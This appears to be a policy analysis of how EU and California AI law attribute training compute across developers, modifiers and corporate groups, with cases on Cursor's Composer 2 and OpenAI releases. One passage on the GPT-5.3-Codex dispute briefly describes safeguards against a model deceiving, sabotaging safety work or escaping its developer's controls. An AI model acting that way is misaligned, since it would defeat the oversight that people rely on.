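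When a consortium has a model developed by several organisations, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider, depending on the case. Either way, the training compute is counted as a single total for the model. Uncertainty about who the provider is matters most before training begins, when someone must estimate the compute. To address this, a consortium agreement can name the member who keeps the count.

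The Commission does not define "on behalf of". The phrase clearly covers a contractor who works to the developer's specification for a fee and hands back the weights, but not a partner who chooses its own training data and sells the result under its own name. Many agreements fall between these, such as one in which a partner trains to a shared plan and is allowed to sell its own version of the model. An auditor would want to know who specified the work, who paid for it and who is allowed to use the result.

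According to the Commission, control of the weights may also be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a downstream actor modified a model. It mentions fine-tuning through an API, an interface that gives customers access to a model on the provider's machines. A customer who uploads examples to such a service chooses the data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights, which suggests that the provider modified the model. If the customer had downloaded the weights and trained them itself, that would suggest the customer was the modifier. Control should mean the power to decide what happens to the weights, because otherwise any data centre that stored them would have control.

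It also matters whether the pretraining company has released its model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to the rules, describes downstream modifiers as actors who adapt a model already on the market. A partner that receives an unreleased checkpoint might therefore be the provider of the finished model rather than a modifier, in which case all of the model's compute would count. But the handover can itself put the checkpoint on the market. According to the Commission, a company that first makes its model available to a downstream actor on the EU market is the provider of that model.

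When an upstream company hands over a model outside the EU and the downstream company builds it into a system that it sells in the EU, the Commission normally treats the upstream company as the provider. If the upstream company has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, the downstream company becomes the provider instead, so a contract can transfer the duties but not remove them.

### Companies under common control

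The guidelines have no rule for corporate groups. They describe a downstream actor as "distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf". A sister company under the same parent is usually a separate legal person, and the AI Act defines a provider as a person or body, not as a group. On a literal reading, the sister company is therefore distinct from the provider, and whether it is a downstream actor depends on whether it acts on the provider's behalf.

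Suppose a parent company plans the whole model in the worked example, then has one subsidiary do the pretraining and another do the continued pretraining. Even if the second subsidiary took no orders from the first, both were working for the parent. If the parent markets the model under its own name, it is the provider because it had the model developed, and all 10.5 units count. If the second subsidiary markets the model instead, one could argue that the first did the pretraining on the second's behalf. Either way, the Commission could count the full total if it could prove who planned the project.

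The literal reading is stronger if the subsidiaries run separate businesses. For example, one might release a model publicly and the other might adapt it for its own customers, just as an outside company could. Common ownership is then weak evidence of how the training came about. The Commission has not said how much weight it would give to ownership in such a case, so a group takes a risk if it relies on its companies being separate.

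If the sister company is grouped with the provider, its 2.5 units are added to the first 8. If it is an independent modifier, the Commission applies a test that may leave it with no duties.

### The one-third test

In the Commission's view, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the test applies only to downstream actors.

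The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, someone who modified a very large model with a small dataset could count as a provider, while someone who modified a small model could use far more data without reaching the limit.

A modifier that becomes a provider has obligations only for its modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary must cover the data it added. If the original was already a model with systemic risk, the modified model counts as one too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks.

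This leaves a gap at the upper threshold. Let B be the compute of an original model that does not exceed 10^25 FLOP, and M the compute of an independent party's modification. As long as M is no more than a third of B, the test does not make the modifier a provider. The combined total can then reach:

B + M ≤ B + B/3 = 4B/3

This can exceed 10^25 only if B is greater than three-quarters of 10^25, or 7.5 × 10^24. The gap therefore covers original models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the possibilities are:

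| Original model | Addition needed to pass 10 | Largest addition within one third | Highest combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | More than 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 8 | More than 2 | 2.67 | 10.67 |
| 9 | More than 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | Any | 3.33 | 13.33 |

The first two stages of the worked model fall inside the gap. Pretraining takes 8 units, and an independent company then adds 2.5 units of continued pretraining. That is 31% of the original compute, so the test does not make the second company a provider, although training has now used 10.5 units in total. The first company never had to assess systemic risk because its model is below the threshold. If the second company had added 2.7 units, it would have become a provider. The inherited 8 units would have counted towards its model's total of 10.7, and the presumption of systemic risk would have applied.

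The gap may be wider for reinforcement learning. The Commission's narrow measure of training compute, which applies to models without systemic risk, arguably leaves out the compute used to generate answers. If only 40% of the compute counted, as in the earlier example, an independent company could use 6.6 units on reinforcement learning, count 2.64 of them, and stay within a third of the original model's 8 units. The cumulative total would be 14.6 units. The Commission could answer that the modifier must use the cumulative measure when assessing whether the finished model poses systemic risk, but the guidelines do not settle this.

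In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* proposed a rule that would have closed this gap. It would have added the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to modify it. If the sum was greater than 10^25, and the modifier knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original figure, the modifier would have been presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the risks of the combined model. In the example of 8 and 2.5 units, the sum of 10.5 exceeds the threshold, so the second company would have had to assess the whole model anew. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines omits this rule, but a drafter who wants to close the gap could restore it.

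Even without that condition, a modifier can't treat 33% as a safe limit. CMS calls the figure a rule of thumb and says the core test is whether the change is significant. The Commission could argue that a modification significantly changes systemic risk if it takes a model over the threshold at which the Act presumes such risk. The guidelines also call for case-by-case assessment and do not bind the courts, which would start from the Act's references to cumulative computation and to whoever "develops" a model. If the two companies had planned the split together, the Commission would have good reason to ask whether the second was acting on behalf of the first.

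The gap is also limited in size, because no single modification within the one-third limit can bring a model from below the threshold to more than a third above it, if all compute is measured in the same way. The 30% margin of error that the Commission allows in compute estimates makes the one-third limit even less exact, so an auditor could not reliably tell a modification of 31% from one of 34%.

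### Modifiers who do not know the original compute

A downstream company often has no access to the original developer's compute records. If it cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed amount:

| Original model | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
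| Any other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The second row applies to the worked model. A company that knows the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP can add up to about 2.7 × 10^24 before it meets the test. A company that cannot find out the original compute can add only 3.3 × 10^22, so the 2.5 × 10^24 of continued pretraining in the example would be 75 times its limit. Only a modifier who knows or can estimate the original compute can therefore use the gap.

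A modifier usually gains nothing under this rule by not knowing the original model's training compute. If that model is above the relevant threshold, the fallback is lower than a third of the true figure. A company also can't use the fallback simply because it didn't ask for the figure. It must be unable to estimate it. If the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, the usual formula will give an estimate.

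The jump between the rows is odd. When a company doesn't know the original model's training compute, it can use a hundred times more compute to modify a model just above 10^25 than one just below it before it counts as a provider, although the model above is presumed to be riskier. The fallback also determines only whether the modifier is a provider. To know whether the modified model exceeds 10^25, the company still needs the original figure, which by assumption it cannot estimate. A supplier could avoid the problem by disclosing the model's training compute to anyone who receives the weights, and a drafter could require that.

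### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. Users found references to Kimi in it and pressed the company for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

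The technical steps resemble the later stages of the worked model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor continued pretraining the model on mostly code, first with sequences of 32,000 tokens and then 256,000, and briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. It then trained all the model's parameters with large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

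The two companies presented this as an ordinary commercial arrangement. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI's hosted training and inference platform, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor had business reasons to train its own model, because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while relying on their models (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). None of these sources suggests that compute thresholds played a part.

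Reports differ on how much compute Cursor added. According to eWeek, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports the same fraction, but only for pretraining compute.

By eWeek's account, Cursor added three times as much compute as went into the base model, which is nine times the one-third criterion. By The Decoder's account, Cursor's continued pretraining alone used three times as much compute as Moonshot's pretraining, and reinforcement learning added more. Cursor would then fail to meet the criterion only if Moonshot's total training compute was at least nine times its pretraining compute, which is implausible.

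Uncertainty about which compute counts does not change this result much. If eWeek's figure includes the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, and the one-third test excludes it, Cursor would still exceed a third unless parameter updates made up less than about 11% of the compute it added. A share measured in chip hours could also differ from one measured in operations, but it would have to be off by a similar factor to change the result.

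Cursor would therefore very probably meet the test for an independent modifier. Fireworks' platform held or ran the model, but Cursor designed the training and chose the data, so Fireworks looks more like a contractor than the modifier. If Cursor markets the model in the EU, it would be the provider of the modified version, while Moonshot would remain the provider of Kimi K2.5. Cursor could argue that a specialised coding model isn't general-purpose, but that argument seems weaker now. The European Commission's April 2025 draft gave it some support with an example of a model trained only on code, which could escape classification because it could do only a narrow set of tasks. The July guidelines do not repeat the example, and Composer 2 started from a general model.

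If the base model supplied a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute, Composer 2 exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if the base used more than 2.5 × 10^24. By the usual formula, training a model with 32 billion active parameters on about 13 trillion tokens uses that much. Robinson's fraction is therefore enough to apply the one-third test, but an auditor would need Moonshot's figures to decide whether Composer 2 is presumed to pose systemic risk.

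The next version, Composer 2.5, depends even less on the base. Cursor says that it starts from the same checkpoint and that 85% of its compute went into additional training. The added compute is about 5.7 times the original, or 17 times the one-third criterion. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. The one-third test would not help attribute that model, because it does not modify an existing one. Under EU rules, attribution would depend on which company has the model developed and places it on the market.

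### California's definitions of developer and affiliate

SB 53's duties depend on three definitions rather than a one-third test, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The definitions are in the chapter of the Business and Professions Code that begins at section 22757.10. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least as much computing power as the technical definition of such a model requires. A large frontier developer also exceeds the $500 million revenue limit, counting its affiliates' revenue. An affiliate is a person who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another person, directly or through intermediaries.

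The legislature thus added affiliates together for revenue but not for compute, and a court could reasonably infer that the difference was deliberate. Suppose a group earns $2 billion a year and one of its subsidiaries, with no revenue of its own, trains the whole worked model at the California scale. The subsidiary is a large frontier developer because the group's revenue counts. If one subsidiary instead does the first 8 units and another does the other 4, neither may be a frontier developer, in which case the group's revenue would be irrelevant.

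That result depends on whether the "person" must itself have used the threshold amount of computing power. One argument for this narrow reading is that the definition already requires the person to have trained a frontier model, so the further words about computing power the person "has used" would add almost nothing unless they referred to the person's own use. On this reading, three unrelated companies could together produce a frontier model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and none of them would be a frontier developer.

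The broad reading starts from the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run as well as the modifications a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". That phrase doesn't require the developer to have trained the earlier model. One can therefore argue that a company meets the technical definition as soon as the finished model does, whoever supplied the first 8 units. But this reading also covers a start-up that makes a small modification to someone else's frontier model. Unlike the Commission, the California legislature set no numerical limit, so the start-up's protection would depend on the word "material" in the definition.

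The narrow reading fits the text of the developer definition better, while the broad one fits the purpose of counting compute cumulatively. Even on the narrow reading, splitting training within a corporate group may not keep it under the threshold. A parent that plans and pays for all 12 units could itself be the person who began the training and intends to use the compute, acting through its subsidiaries. A developer that pays a contractor to run the last stage has also used the contractor's machines, in the ordinary sense of "used". The harder cases are subsidiaries that planned their own work and partners that each paid for their own stage.

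A legislature could remove most of the doubt about groups by amending the definition to count the computing power that a person "together with its affiliates" has used to train the model. The sister company's 4 units would then count along with the first 8. The amendment should count only compute used on the same model, so that a group doesn't reach the threshold merely by owning several unrelated small models.

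### Ownership, control and acting in concert

A rule that counts several parties' compute together can be based on who owns the parties, who controls them or whether they agreed to work together.

American export controls provide an example of an ownership test. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that under the old standard, the restrictions on a listed company extended only to foreign entities that were not "legally distinct" from it, such as branch offices. Separate subsidiaries were not automatically covered. In September 2025, citing concerns about diversion, the Bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the restrictions to any entity that listed parties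 own by at least 50%.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained two months later that the rule counts direct and indirect holdings and adds the listed owners' shares together. If one listed company owns 30% of a business and another owns 25%, the rule covers the business. If a listed company owns 60% of a subsidiary, which owns 60% of another company, the rule covers that other company too, because the subsidiary is itself restricted. This holds even though the listed company's economic share of the last company is only 36%.

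The Bureau suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the Bureau has not changed the rule, which will take effect again after that date unless the Bureau acts. Because the suspension followed trade negotiations, it provides little evidence of how well the ownership test works.

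A 50% rule is easy to apply because share registers usually show who owns what, but a company could avoid it by holding 49%. The rule would also need changes before it could attribute compute. The export rule covers companies owned by a listed owner, but sister companies don't own each other, so a compute rule would have to cover companies with a common parent. It should also attribute all the compute a subsidiary used on the shared model to an owner of half its shares, since counting only half would understate the compute that went into the model. If a joint venture had two equal owners, the full amount would then be attributed to each of them.

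A control test like SB 53's definition of an affiliate covers a company whose 40% shareholder appoints most of the board. It also covers sister companies without any special provision. But the regulator has to examine voting agreements, board rights and vetoes, and the outcome can be hard to predict, especially when no shareholder has a majority. For example, if three investors hold a third each, none controls the company alone, but two who always vote together do.

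Both tests miss independent partners. A test of acting in concert adds up the compute of parties who agreed to train one model together, whatever the ownership. It is wider than the EU's "on behalf of", which requires one party to act for another, while partners in a joint project may each act for themselves. It is also harder to prove, because the evidence lies in contracts, plans and messages. Applied to a second company that adds 2.5 units to the developer's 8, the tests give these results:

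| The second company is | 50% ownership | Control | Acting in concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wholly owned subsidiary | Added | Added | Added if there is a shared plan |
| A sister company under one parent | Added only if the rule looks to the common parent | Added | Added if there is a shared plan |
| 40% owned, with most of its board chosen by the developer | Not added | Added | Added if there is a shared plan |
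| An independent partner in a joint training project | Not added | Not added | Added |
| A stranger who downloads published weights | Not added | Not added | Not added |

The main danger of a concert test is that ordinary supply could count as a joint project. A chip seller, a cloud company and a licensor all have agreements with the developer, and all contribute to the model in some sense. Moonshot authorised Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5, but a licence alone does not show that the two companies designed Composer 2 together. A drafter could limit the test to parties that agreed, before or during the training, how they would train the particular model and divide the work. Cloud companies would then stay outside the rule unless they helped plan the training.

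For most laws, control is the best starting point, with 50% ownership creating a rebuttable presumption of control. This gives corporate groups a clear line in the usual case and still covers a minority owner who runs the company. A narrow test for acting in concert can then cover joint projects between independent firms. A modifier outside both tests is a genuine third party, for which a proportionate limit like the Commission's one-third criterion makes sense, preferably with the sum condition from the April 2025 draft.

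## Adding up a series of releases and modifications

Under the Commission's one-third test, an independent company can add up to a third of a model's original training compute without becoming a provider. If three companies modify a model in turn, each building on the previous company's version, each can stay within the limit while the compute in the model more than doubles. Any rule that is applied to one modification at a time has this weakness, including rules about when a developer must retest its own model.

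### How small steps compound

Suppose each modification adds just under a third of the compute already in the model, and each modified model becomes the baseline for the next. Every step then multiplies the total by almost 4/3:

total after n steps ≈ original compute × (4/3)^n

After three steps the total is about 2.4 times the original, so an 8-unit model would reach almost 19 units. After four steps it is about 3.2 times the original, which would bring the same model to about 25 units.

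Repeated modification also widens the gap at the EU's upper threshold of 10 units. A single modification within the limit can take a model past the threshold only if the model starts above 7.5 units. With two modifications, the starting point falls to about 5.6 units, with three to 4.2, and with four to 3.2. If three companies modified a 5-unit model in turn, it could grow to about 6.7, 8.9 and then 11.9 units without any of them adding more than a third of the compute of the model it received.

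Fixing the baseline slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If each company may add just under a third of the original 8 units, however much the others have added, three companies can nearly double the model to 16 units and a fourth can take it to almost 19. A rule therefore has to add the modifications together as well as specify the baseline.

The Commission's criterion refers to the original model, which suggests a fixed baseline. But a company that starts from someone else's modified version could claim this version is its original, and a company that releases several versions could claim each is a separate modification. Only independent modifiers can use these arguments, because the lifecycle rule counts every update by the provider and its contractors.

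In the worked model, independent companies could have carried out both later stages. The stages are 31% and 14% of their own baselines, each less than a third, but together they add 50% to the original.

A threshold set as a fixed amount of compute can miss a series of modifications, just as one set as a fraction can. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, so two rounds of 2 × 10^25 might each have fallen below it, despite totaling 4 × 10^25.

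### Choosing a baseline and a period

A rule can add up changes in at least four ways. To compare them, suppose a developer must do a new full safety assessment whenever the counted changes use more than a third as much compute as the baseline model. No current law has exactly this rule. The developer has fully assessed its 8-unit model and then releases either the two later stages of the worked model or a series of half-unit updates.

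| Changes the rule counts | Two stages of 2.5 and 1.5 units | Updates of 0.5 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Each release alone | No new assessment | No new assessment |
| All changes since the original model | Assessment after reinforcement learning | Assessment at the sixth update and every later one |
| All changes since the last full assessment | Assessment after reinforcement learning | Assessment at the sixth update, then at the fourteenth |
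| All changes within 12 months | Assessment after reinforcement learning, if both stages fall within 12 months | Assessment at the sixth update if they are monthly, never if they are quarterly |

Counting each release separately is the least work for a developer that updates often, because it usually only has to compare that release's compute with the threshold. This rule catches a single large retraining but misses growth in smaller steps, however large the total, so it also gives developers a reason to split one large update into several.

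Counting all compute added since the original model catches both series, but the total never goes down. After the sixth half-unit update, the developer has added 3 units, or 37.5% of the original, and every later release is also above a third. The developer would have to repeat the full assessment for each one, even if it had finished the last assessment a week before. A drafter could soften this by requiring an assessment only at each further third of the original compute, but that would still be a poor measure for an old model. Once an 8-unit model had grown to 40 units, adding 2.7 units would require a new assessment even though it was less than 7% of the current total.

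If the count restarts after each full assessment, how often the developer must assess its model depends on how much unassessed change it makes. The developer assesses its 11-unit model at the sixth update and can then add another 3.67 units before the next assessment, which takes it to the fourteenth update. It can never release a model whose unassessed additions exceed a third of the last assessed total. But the rule has to define a full assessment. Otherwise the developer could run a few superficial tests on the 10.5-unit version, call them an assessment, and then treat reinforcement learning as a change of only 14%. If it had assessed the 10.5-unit version in full, restarting the count there would be reasonable.

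Counting only the updates made within a fixed period, as merger law does for some repeated purchases, makes the rule easy to plan around because a developer can spread updates out. Four half-unit updates a year add 2 units to an 8-unit model, increasing its compute by 25% in the first year and by a smaller percentage each year after that. After three years the model has 14 units of compute, 75% more than the version the developer assessed. The developer's obligations also depend on timing, since delaying an update by a few weeks can remove an earlier one from the count.

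The EU already uses an assessed baseline for high-risk AI systems, including some used in recruitment and medicine. A provider assesses such a system before selling it. A later change is generally a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. With a broader definition, more later changes count as planned.

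CERRE also gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm levels for patients recovering on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other two systems then receive scores from a different distribution and may perform worse, although nobody has changed them. Counting compute would be no better at detecting this, because recalibration might take very little computation.

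For repeated model updates, the best of the four methods is to count changes since the last full assessment. A drafter could also require a developer that keeps releasing updates to carry out a full assessment at least once a year, however little compute the updates use. Slow growth would then still lead to a new assessment, which a 12-month counting period would not ensure because it lets the developer stop counting older updates.

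### Crossing a threshold and updating a report

An update that takes a model over a compute threshold imposes duties for the first time, while an update to a model already above the threshold can require a new assessment or report. The count towards the threshold has to include all compute from the beginning, and only the count for reassessment can restart after each assessment. If the threshold count also restarted, the developer in the worked example could assess its 8-unit model, add 4 units and claim that it had never reached 10.

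SB 53's counting rule adds later training to the 10^26 total. A separate provision requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the law in the online archive AGORA). Giving an outside party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

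The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, which developers often publish to describe a model's abilities and safety tests, is enough if it contains this information.

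The fifth update in the half-unit series takes the model over the threshold, to 10.5 units. On the most natural reading, this makes it a new frontier model, so the developer must file a report. The sixth, seventh and eighth updates each add less than 5%, and together they add 14% to the 10.5-unit version. Whether any of them requires another report depends on the meaning of "substantially modified", which the statute doesn't define.

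SB 53 instead requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. The developer therefore chooses the measure and the baseline. A framework that compared each release only with the previous one would seem to satisfy this provision, although a court might reject an unreasonable test. The developer must follow its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports but don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no stated test to hold them to.

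No state agency has an express duty to settle the question. From 2027, the California Department of Technology will annually review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a substantial modification. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General make rules about the definitions under review. Under the final law, the Department only makes recommendations to the legislature. To prevent small-step releases, a legislature could require the framework to count all changes since the last version for which the developer published a full report.

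Large developers must send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, regardless of whether an update is substantial. But this duty covers the assessments that the developer makes, and the provision doesn't itself require a new one each quarter.

In the EU, the lifecycle rule treats a provider's updated model as the same model, so the provider's duties continue without anyone having to find that the model is new. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance with the AI Act. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code's safety chapter. The framework has a separate heading for updates to model reports.

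Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code, the company records why it accepts a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If the justification depended on the model being unable to plan a cyberattack by itself, an update that gave it this ability would undermine the justification, however little compute the update used. Checking every update against the same justification could also catch a series of small changes, but only if the developer had written specific conditions and tested for them.

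### What developers say about retesting

A developer could set its own trigger in effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods. Suppose methods become twice as efficient between the pretraining and later stages of the model in the worked example. The later 4 units then count as 8, so the model's effective compute has doubled, while its raw compute has grown by only 50%. Effective compute reflects progress that raw compute misses, but it depends on the developer's own estimate of efficiency, which is a serious weakness in a legal test. An elapsed-time trigger needs no such estimate, but it treats a year of minor corrections the same as a year of intensive training.

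OpenAI's published policies rely more on testing capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, which lets the company release better models more often. OpenAI therefore uses "scalable" evaluations, which it can repeat for each release, and periodically checks them with deeper investigations. Compute would be an unreliable trigger for testing these updates, since a model can gain new abilities with less training.

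*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised that version for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall that the company had updated the document. If a developer can choose which modifications its policy covers, a series of fine-tuned versions may never undergo those tests.

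The newer governance framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, applies to models that the Californian and European laws cover. These models go through scalable evaluations before deployment, and OpenAI may also assess risks during development and after release. The company treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. A good result for last year's version is therefore weak evidence about this year's, even if the developer has hardly trained the model since.

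Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The company has proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish a system card with each model and update it if they substantially modify the model. This wording is close to California's and raises the same question of what counts as substantial.

### Two disputed releases

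OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said it was not a frontier model. No American law required such a report at the time. Goldman and Kahn report that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised OpenAI and other companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models.

The choice of baseline matters here too. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reports that in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than the earlier GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. That is a large change from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was OpenAI's most capable model. A company can say without contradiction that a release is a large improvement on an earlier model and that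 it isn't the company's most capable.

OpenAI published some safety results a month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched its Safety Evaluations Hub. The model scored 0.96 against human testers' attempts to get around its safety rules, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of the same kind, where it did worse than OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini. The scores eWeek lists cover factual accuracy and resistance to misuse, not whether the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

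Under SB 53, OpenAI's answer would not be enough by itself, because the law's definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on whether the model is its developer's best. If GPT-4.1 were released today, the dispute would depend first on its total compute. If it had started from the weights of an earlier frontier model, the earlier compute would count, and OpenAI would have to decide whether it was a new model or a substantially modified version, either of which would need a report.

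A February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a different part of the same law, SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken that framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the group's argument that a model with "High" cybersecurity risk needed safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI had published a system card, so nobody was arguing that the release was too minor to need one.

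Each side can cite part of OpenAI's 2025 framework. The column of required safeguards for High cybersecurity capability includes protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. The neighbouring column, on risks, describes models that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests or in its experts' judgement. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

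Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI maintained it had complied with SB 53.

The case is still relevant to small-step releases because a version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and knowledge of GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The dispute also indicates what could happen if a developer wrote an unclear test for substantial modifications, because SB 53 would make that test binding too.

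If a developer decides an update is too small to report, outsiders may have little to examine. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In both disputes, the public could at least see a new model name, but an unannounced change to an existing model would be harder to notice.

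### Measuring changes in behaviour

A regulator could compare a model's behaviour before and after a change instead of counting compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two direct measures of behavioural change and discusses compute, cost and data as possible substitutes for them. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

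The first measure compares capability profiles. Evaluators give both models tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains. They then add up the differences between the levels, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

profile distance = |change in domain 1| + ... + |change in domain 4|

The regulator may treat the altered model as new if this distance, called the L1 distance, exceeds a set limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer it to a measure of only the largest single change because L1 distances add up over successive modifications when each ability keeps moving in the same direction.

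For example, suppose the limit is 1 point and three updates each raise a different domain by 0.4. The L1 distance from the original model is 0.4 after the first update, 0.8 after the second and 1.2 after the third, which exceeds the limit. The largest change in any single domain stays at 0.4, so a rule based on that measure would never apply.

The second measure compares answers to individual test questions. A model can keep the same capability level while getting different questions right. Conversely, it can give identical answers to all the easier questions and improve sharply on the hardest ones, which changes its profile while leaving most answers alone. The study uses a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which other researchers developed to compare pairs of models:

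CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree simply because each is often right. Suppose two versions of a model each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 90. Unrelated models with those scores would agree about 65% of the time, so CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The preferred form of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

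That version can give a model a score of zero when it is compared with an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model gives 80% probability to the correct option on every two-option question. Its observed agreement with the copy is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and its expected agreement is also 0.68, so CAPA is zero. A regulator would therefore need to compare the original model with itself first and judge the altered model against that score. Using only the models' final choices avoids this problem, but CAPA's developers found that this simpler form predicted less about how models behave together.

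Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models, because a question-by-question comparison depends heavily on the choice of tests and would need a very large selection to represent everything such a model can do. But a profile may hardly change when a model gets better at a few specific tasks, and a regulator would want to know if one of those tasks is dangerous. A sensible rule could use profiles to track general change and add question-level tests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

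The study reports no new experiments and leaves the limit for each measure as a policy decision. The evidence for CAPA comes from earlier work on other questions, which found that models scored similar models more favourably and that a model gained less from training on another's annotations when the two were similar. These results suggest that agreement between answers measures something real, but they don't establish how different a model must be to need a new safety report.

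Testing every update in this way could be burdensome, so the study also proposes modifying several models by varying amounts, measuring the difference in their profiles, and checking whether compute or another measure could predict the change in behaviour. The relationship between compute and behaviour would probably differ between methods. Some forms of fine-tuning change only a small part of a model and use much less compute than retraining all of it. Removing an ability is also much easier than adding one. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, can change its behaviour without any training.

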